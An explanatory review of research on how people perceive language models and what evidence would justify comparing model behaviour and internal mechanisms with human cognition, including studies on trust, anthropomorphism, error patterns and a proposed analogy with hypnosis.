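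People's expectations may be changing too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys in which people rated abilities such as reasoning and remembering in language models on a seven-point scale. The average rating fell from 5.58 in November 2024 to 5.22 in August 2025, although the models had improved. Greater familiarity with the models might explain the drop, but the surveys questioned different people, and some of those in the second had just used a model's answers, which were often unreliable.

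### Tool, machine or companion?

In *From tools to thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected the American public's metaphors for AI, which included a tool, an assistant, a computer, a genie and a friend. If such comparisons shape expectations, changing the comparison should change how people use a model.

Chen and colleagues showed three groups of people videos of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. Among the 470 people in the first survey, those who saw the companion video rated models' cognitive abilities at 5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for everyone else, and their emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. But they trusted models' answers less than people who saw the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77).

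One possible reason is that people separate intelligence from feeling. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities and to judge which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants could change each answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who considered ChatGPT more intelligent followed its advice more often, while those who thought it had more feelings followed it slightly less often. The researchers did not vary these beliefs, so the study cannot show that they caused the difference.

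Making a chatbot more human-like also does little to change how intelligent people think it is. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The version designed to be most human-like had a person's name, used informal language and emojis, varied its response speed and expressed warmth. People rated it more human-like than the plainest version, but not more intelligent or competent. Its effect on trust differed between countries.

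Wording alone seems to matter even less. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people articles about language models or recommendation systems that referred either to how models "think and make the decisions they do" or to "the mechanisms behind them". Across 718 participants, the human-like wording had little or no effect on views on issues such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace human experts. A separate group of 97 became more negative about AI's effect on society after reading warnings about its dangers, so a single reading session could change opinions. Years of reading about models that "think" might still have an effect.

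These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiment in which people gave "Morgan" too much work, because that experiment measured which tasks people assigned to the AI rather than their general opinion of it. A comparison could change which tasks people trust a model to perform without changing how much they trust it on average.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment, with 604 people, had a similar result. Participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of an invented AI system, whose explanations sometimes contradicted its answers. For example, it might answer that people can dive at a sunken city, then add that the authorities have banned diving there. Overall, people agreed with the system about 75% of the time whichever video they had seen. But those who saw the machine video reacted more strongly to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of the consistent answers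 and 57% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all participants. The machine video also explained how language models generate text, which may have helped people more than the word "machine" did.

Users' expectations can change how a model behaves. In an experiment that MIT News reported in 2023, researchers told people different things about the motives of a chatbot that gave mental health advice. Everyone used the same chatbot, but people who believed it was caring rated its advice more highly than others did. They also wrote to it more warmly, and it replied more warmly. A user's messages become part of the model's context, so a user who expects a caring companion may write messages that lead the model to respond like one.

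## What evidence would justify a comparison with human cognition?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare language models with human minds at all, while others think the usual reasons for refusing are no better than the comparisons. The two sides are often arguing about different claims. Saying that a model reasons is different from saying that it reasons the way people do, just as an aeroplane flies but doesn't flap its wings.

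### Objections to comparing models with people

One objection is that people anthropomorphise, or treat things that aren't human as if they were. In the 1960s, users attributed understanding to ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own sentences into questions. The impression of talking to a mind is therefore poor evidence that there is one. Anthropomorphism explains why people might believe in machine minds without good evidence, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. It is also a weak objection to experiments that measure error rates and probabilities.

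In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means partly random). They argued that a model learns only the form of language, that is, which words tend to occur together. Because meaning also depends on things outside the text, such as what the words refer to and what the speaker intends, they concluded that a model strings together plausible words without understanding them.

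The objection's weak point is the step from what a model trains on to what it can learn. Millière and Buckner compare the crudest version of the objection to Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. Models do memorise some passages, but they also produce text that isn't in their training data. More careful sceptics say, much as Chollet does, that models succeed only on problems close to their training examples. To test this, the sceptics must specify beforehand what makes two problems close. The premise about meaning is harder to test, because no score can settle whether understanding a word requires contact with the world.

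Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues object to the logic of many comparisons:

1. If a model works like a person, it will behave like a person.
2. The model behaves like a person.
3. Therefore, it works like a person.

Matching human behavior doesn't show that a model works as people do, because a system that works differently could behave in the same way. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call this mistaken inference the "ascription fallacy" in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. Their main example is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained further on over ten million choices people had made in psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well in many tasks, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. But it was trained to match people's choices, so we would expect a match whether or not it works as people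 do.

Da Pelo and colleagues also tested models that lacked Centaur's special training. They used one task, in which people make two choices in a row to earn a reward. Some of these models, when given a description of the task, fit the human data about as well as Centaur did, so a good fit doesn't require that training. However, this doesn't show that any of the models works differently from people, and all of them had learned from human text.

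The argument from logic is weakest when it treats all evidence as if it had to be proof. A match can make a shared mechanism more likely without establishing it:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same mechanism) ÷ P(match | different mechanism)

A match between model and human behavior is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism when the match would be unlikely without one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that we start by giving a shared mechanism a 20% chance. If equal test scores are certain with a shared mechanism and 80% likely without one, finding them raises that chance only to 24%. If a shared strange pattern of errors is 80% likely with a shared mechanism and 5% likely without one, finding it raises the chance from 20% to 80%.

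### Objections to dismissing them

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for a common dismissal of language models, in which people conclude that a model can't reason because pretraining rewards it for predicting tokens, so predicting tokens must be all it does. They object that post-training rewards other things, and that the objective that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does.

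The argument is fallacious, so it leaves open whether models can reason. A model's design can still limit its abilities. For example, some kinds of transformer provably can't solve certain problems without extra steps.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise claims that a model is "just" a next-token predictor or "just" a machine. They say the same reasoning would make people "just next-child producers", since evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. Human evolution is evidence that a simple objective can produce a complicated system.

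This comparison refutes the rule that simple objectives always produce simple systems, but it doesn't show that predicting text produces a mind. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that our ancestors may have faced a richer environment than text and had to compete for resources, which could have helped cognition develop. They don't argue that models think, and they set aside whether models think like people.

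The strongest form of the claim that a model is "just a machine" makes thinking human by definition. Hussain and colleagues reply that scientists gained a lot by applying words such as "emotion" and "self-awareness" to animals. The milder claim is that we should demand very good evidence before we say that a machine thinks, because people anthropomorphise so readily. Hussain and colleagues counter this by pointing to anthropocentrism, the opposite tendency to see human abilities as too special for anything else to have. For example, people often prefer human advice to advice from an algorithm that does as well or better. But the two biases don't necessarily cancel out, and we can't tell which one is at work in a particular judgement just from knowing that both exist.

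Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf divide anthropocentric bias into two kinds. The first is assuming that a model lacks a competence because it performs badly. The second is denying that a model is competent because it succeeds by a method people don't use. To show that a model has a competence despite failing, researchers need to test it with the obstacle to its performance removed. Recognizing that a model can succeed by an unfamiliar method supports only the claim that it has abilities of some kind. If a model does arithmetic competently but differently from people, comparing it with a person will be a poor way to predict its mistakes.

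### Does prediction lead to human-like principles?

Sripada defends the stronger claim that models resemble people in how they think. He argued on Mindscape that people also learn largely by prediction. In a 1980 experiment, for example, people read sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks", and their brain activity changed a fraction of a second after the unexpected word.

Sripada then draws on an idea that Rosa Cao and Dan Yamins call contravariance. An easy problem, such as sorting pictures into ten categories, has many solutions, so two learners may solve it in different ways. With a million categories, far fewer solutions work, and independent learners are more likely to arrive at similar ones. Predicting human text is an extremely general problem, which also limits the solutions that work. Sripada adds that the transformer's design, which he compares to a production system,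 narrows the options further, an effect he calls architectural canalization.

The argument depends on people and models solving the same problem. A child mostly predicts sights, sounds and the effects of actions, while a model predicts text, so they might reach different solutions even if both problems are very hard. The learners also need to be independent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a feature of human cognition is probably a general principle of intelligence if it also emerges in systems shaped by different pressures. But models learn from human text, so they may be copying our thinking, as Levine suggests.

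Contravariance also suggests that models should become more human-like as they learn to solve harder problems. Sripada says that larger models tend to match brain activity better, though he calls the evidence mixed. The trend is less clear in behaviour. Hou and colleagues found that the larger of their 54 models were not consistently closer to people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues note in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) that larger models don't necessarily predict people's reading times better either.

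Language models need far more text than children do, which Sripada calls an embarrassment for his position. He replies that two minds can end up with the same contents even if one acquired them less efficiently, and that a few small design changes might close the gap. Nobody has yet found those changes, so his reply is still mostly speculative.

### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

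Matching the human score on a test is the weakest evidence, partly because the questions, or similar ones, may be in the model's training text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also points out that models soon beat the human scores on new tests of language understanding. The same models made obvious mistakes elsewhere, so their scores don't show that they understand language better than people do.

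Even a genuine success supports only a limited conclusion. Ong (2024) explains in *GPT-ology, Computational Models, Silicon Sampling* that if a model trained only on text can do something, such training is enough for that ability, though people may acquire it in another way. A failure supports even less, because a newer model trained on text could succeed. For example, if a model can't work out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", that doesn't show that the task takes experience with real objects.

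Making the same pattern of errors as people is better evidence, provided that the materials are matched. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* matches them by keeping the right answer and the tempting wrong answer the same whether or not they conflict, so a difference in errors can't come from one word being more common than another. It also matters that the materials are new. GPT-3 made the same mistake as people when it rated "Linda is a feminist bank teller" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", but this example is famous and could have been in its training data.

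A model's pattern of errors often matches people's only in direction, as in Hou and colleagues' Stroop and memory tasks. It can also match a group's average without matching anyone in the group. For example, if half the group always answers A and the other half always answers B, a model that picks between A and B at random has the same average.

Researchers must also decide which measurement of a model corresponds to which measurement of a person. They might compare a word's surprisal with the time people take to read it, or the similarity of a model's internal representations of two things with how similar people judge those things to be. Shah and colleagues call such a choice a linking hypothesis and warn that a good fit under one linking hypothesis may disappear under another.

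A third kind of evidence is that models and people respond the same way when a task is changed. People find a green L among red Ls almost immediately, however many red Ls there are. If green Ts are added, no single feature picks out the target, and people take longer as the number of letters grows. Sripada reports that models that process images show the same effect. This pattern is more informative than a single score because the theory predicts which changes will make the task harder and which won't.

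When a comparison fails, it is typically because the same manipulation affects a model differently than a person. For instance, people tend to take longer on harder problems, and reasoning models tend to write more tokens, which can be counted as thinking time. But a chain of thought can be long because of its format or style, and in some cases researchers can read the answer from the model's internal activity before it has written any reasoning. In such cases, a longer chain of thought on harder problems would be weak evidence of how much effort the answer took.

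An internal mechanism is stronger evidence, as long as researchers confirm it by intervening in the model. Millière and Buckner describe a study of how models choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at choosing the right verb, so it must have been using that information. The line-breaking study of Claude used the same kind of test.

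Without an intervention, even a striking internal pattern is hard to interpret. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate how similar pairs of years were, from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to treat years far from the present as closer together, much as people are less sensitive to differences between large quantities. For two past years i and j, the researchers compared the ratings with

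distance = |log(2025 − i) − log(2025 − j)|

Using natural logarithms, this formula puts 1625 and 1725 about 0.3 apart and 1915 and 2015 about 2.4 apart, although each pair spans a century. Li and colleagues also found artificial neurons that responded more to years than to other numbers. In several models, these neurons' average activity was lowest for a particular year and rose for years further away, but the researchers didn't test whether changing this activity would change the ratings. They also found similarly uneven spacing between years in separate models that represent the meaning of text, so the pattern may come from how people write about time.

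An intervention shows how the model works but can't by itself show that people work the same way. That requires a theory of the human mechanism specific enough to compare with what researchers find in the model. Brain scans can't easily replace such a theory. Centaur's internal activity became more like human brain activity after its training, but Da Pelo and colleagues found high similarity in models without that training too.

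The strongest evidence is a new prediction that comes true, especially when it follows from the proposed mechanism. Sutton reports an example, a link between transformers' attention patterns and people's eye movements in reading. This link would be surprising if people and models retrieved earlier words in entirely different ways. It would be even better if researchers used a model to predict an effect in people that no psychologist had looked for, and an experiment then confirmed it.

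A language model's successful prediction is less impressive if a much simpler model makes it too. For example, a table of word frequencies can partly predict reading times, because people read common words faster. Researchers therefore need to show that the language model predicts something the simpler model does not. In *The potential – and the pitfalls*, Shah and Varma (2025) argued that prediction mattered more than explanation when using language models to study people. A year later, both co-authored the paper that calls a behavioural match insufficient and recommends comparing models and running interventions. Centaur is a good reason for this change in position, since it predicts people's choices well but does not establish how people make them.

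### When people and models take different tests

All five kinds of evidence depend on people and models doing comparable tasks, and small differences in the instructions can matter a lot. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models "What color is the word in this image?" about colour words in coloured ink. The question could reasonably mean the colour of the ink or the colour that the word names. In one model, Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, the written word still interfered when the question was worded differently, but the amount of interference depended on how specific the question was. Part of an apparent failure to ignore the word may therefore be a misunderstanding of the task.

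The mix of items can also create a difference. In that study, 90 of the 100 images showed a word that conflicted with its ink. People usually show less interference when most words conflict, because they come to expect the conflict. A model that receives each image separately can't adapt in this way, so comparing it with people who had seen the whole series would be unfair.

People often get practice before an experiment starts. In Hou and colleagues' n-back letter-matching task, the models got no practice, though people in the original study did. This could make models look worse. But a model may have read thousands of descriptions of a well-known task in training, a form of practice most volunteers haven't had.

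Models usually have an advantage in memory load because they can reread material that people have to remember. If a model matches people under these conditions, its score may hide a real difference in memory. If it does worse, as most models did in the n-back task, forgetting is an unlikely explanation, so the difference is more interesting than it appears from the raw scores.

Researchers could change the conditions for one side and measure again, for example by letting people see the earlier letters or giving models worked examples in place of practice. If a difference disappears, it came from the conditions. Researchers could also compare the probabilities a small model gives to correct and incorrect sentences, as in BLiMP, instead of asking it for a judgement, because the model may have learned the grammar but be unable to follow the question.

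### Do language models resemble people under hypnosis?

Riva, Wiederhold and Mantovani (2025), in *Automatic minds*, compare language models with hypnotised people. They argue that both respond automatically, monitor their own answers poorly, and let an immediate cue override what they know. The cue is the hypnotist's suggestion for people and the prompt for models.

Riva and colleagues base this comparison on a theory by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, in which routine actions compete automatically and a supervisory system steps in when a situation is new or difficult. They think hypnosis weakens the supervisory system and that models don't have one. They acknowledge that a hypnotised person has a body, feelings and a lifetime of memories, and say the similarity is only functional.

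Their paper is a review and contains no experiment that compares models with hypnotised people. Several of its claims could be checked, however.

| Claim | Possible test | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic responses dominate | Give one Stroop task to models and to the same people with and without hypnosis | Smaller models show far more interference than ordinary people, but the largest show little more |
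| Monitoring is weak | Compare confidence in right and wrong answers | Models' stated confidence is less informative than people's |
| Immediate cues override stable knowledge | Give a familiar word a new meaning in the prompt | The old meaning still interferes |
| Smaller models are more "suggestible" | Put a false detail in a question and count how often models of different sizes accept it | Riva and colleagues cite none |

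The evidence on monitoring fits the analogy best. Hou and colleagues asked models general-knowledge questions and had them rate their confidence. They estimated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance was 0.71 for people and 0.57 for models, where 0.5 would mean that confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In a separate task where models bet on their answers, 37 of the 54 models always chose the same bet.

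But the probabilities the models assigned to their answers separated right from wrong about as well as people's ratings did. The models had useful information about their own accuracy, but their stated confidence didn't reflect it. This resembles a theory of hypnosis that Riva and colleagues discuss, in which people form intentions normally but aren't aware of them. It could also mean that developers never trained these models to give accurate confidence ratings. If a little training on such ratings fixed the problem, the comparison with hypnosis wouldn't help explain it.

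The claims about habits and cues are harder to test together. If automatic responses dominate, a model should give the usual answer even when the prompt asks for another, but if immediate cues dominate, it should give the answer the prompt asks for. Riva and colleagues could explain either result unless they say in advance when each influence should dominate.

The evidence from people is mixed. Riva and colleagues report that hypnosis increases Stroop interference. But in 2002, Amir Raz and colleagues told highly suggestible people under hypnosis that they would later see the words as meaningless symbols, and this greatly reduced the interference. The effect seems to depend on what the hypnotist suggests. A closer test would be to give models and hypnotised people the same suggestion and see whether their errors change in the same way.

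The test would also need comparison groups of people who are tired, distracted or in a hurry, since they rely more on habit and check their answers less. Hypnosis is a useful comparison only if models resemble hypnotised people more than these groups. False memories are one way to test this, since Riva and colleagues say that hypnosis makes people more prone to them. The models in Hou and colleagues' study falsely recognised fewer related words than ordinary people did. This counts against the analogy, although the models could still see the original list.

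Riva and colleagues also claim that the listener or reader supplies much of the meaning in what a hypnotised person or a model says. They don't describe anything a model would do differently if this were false, so none of the five kinds of evidence could count for or against the claim.
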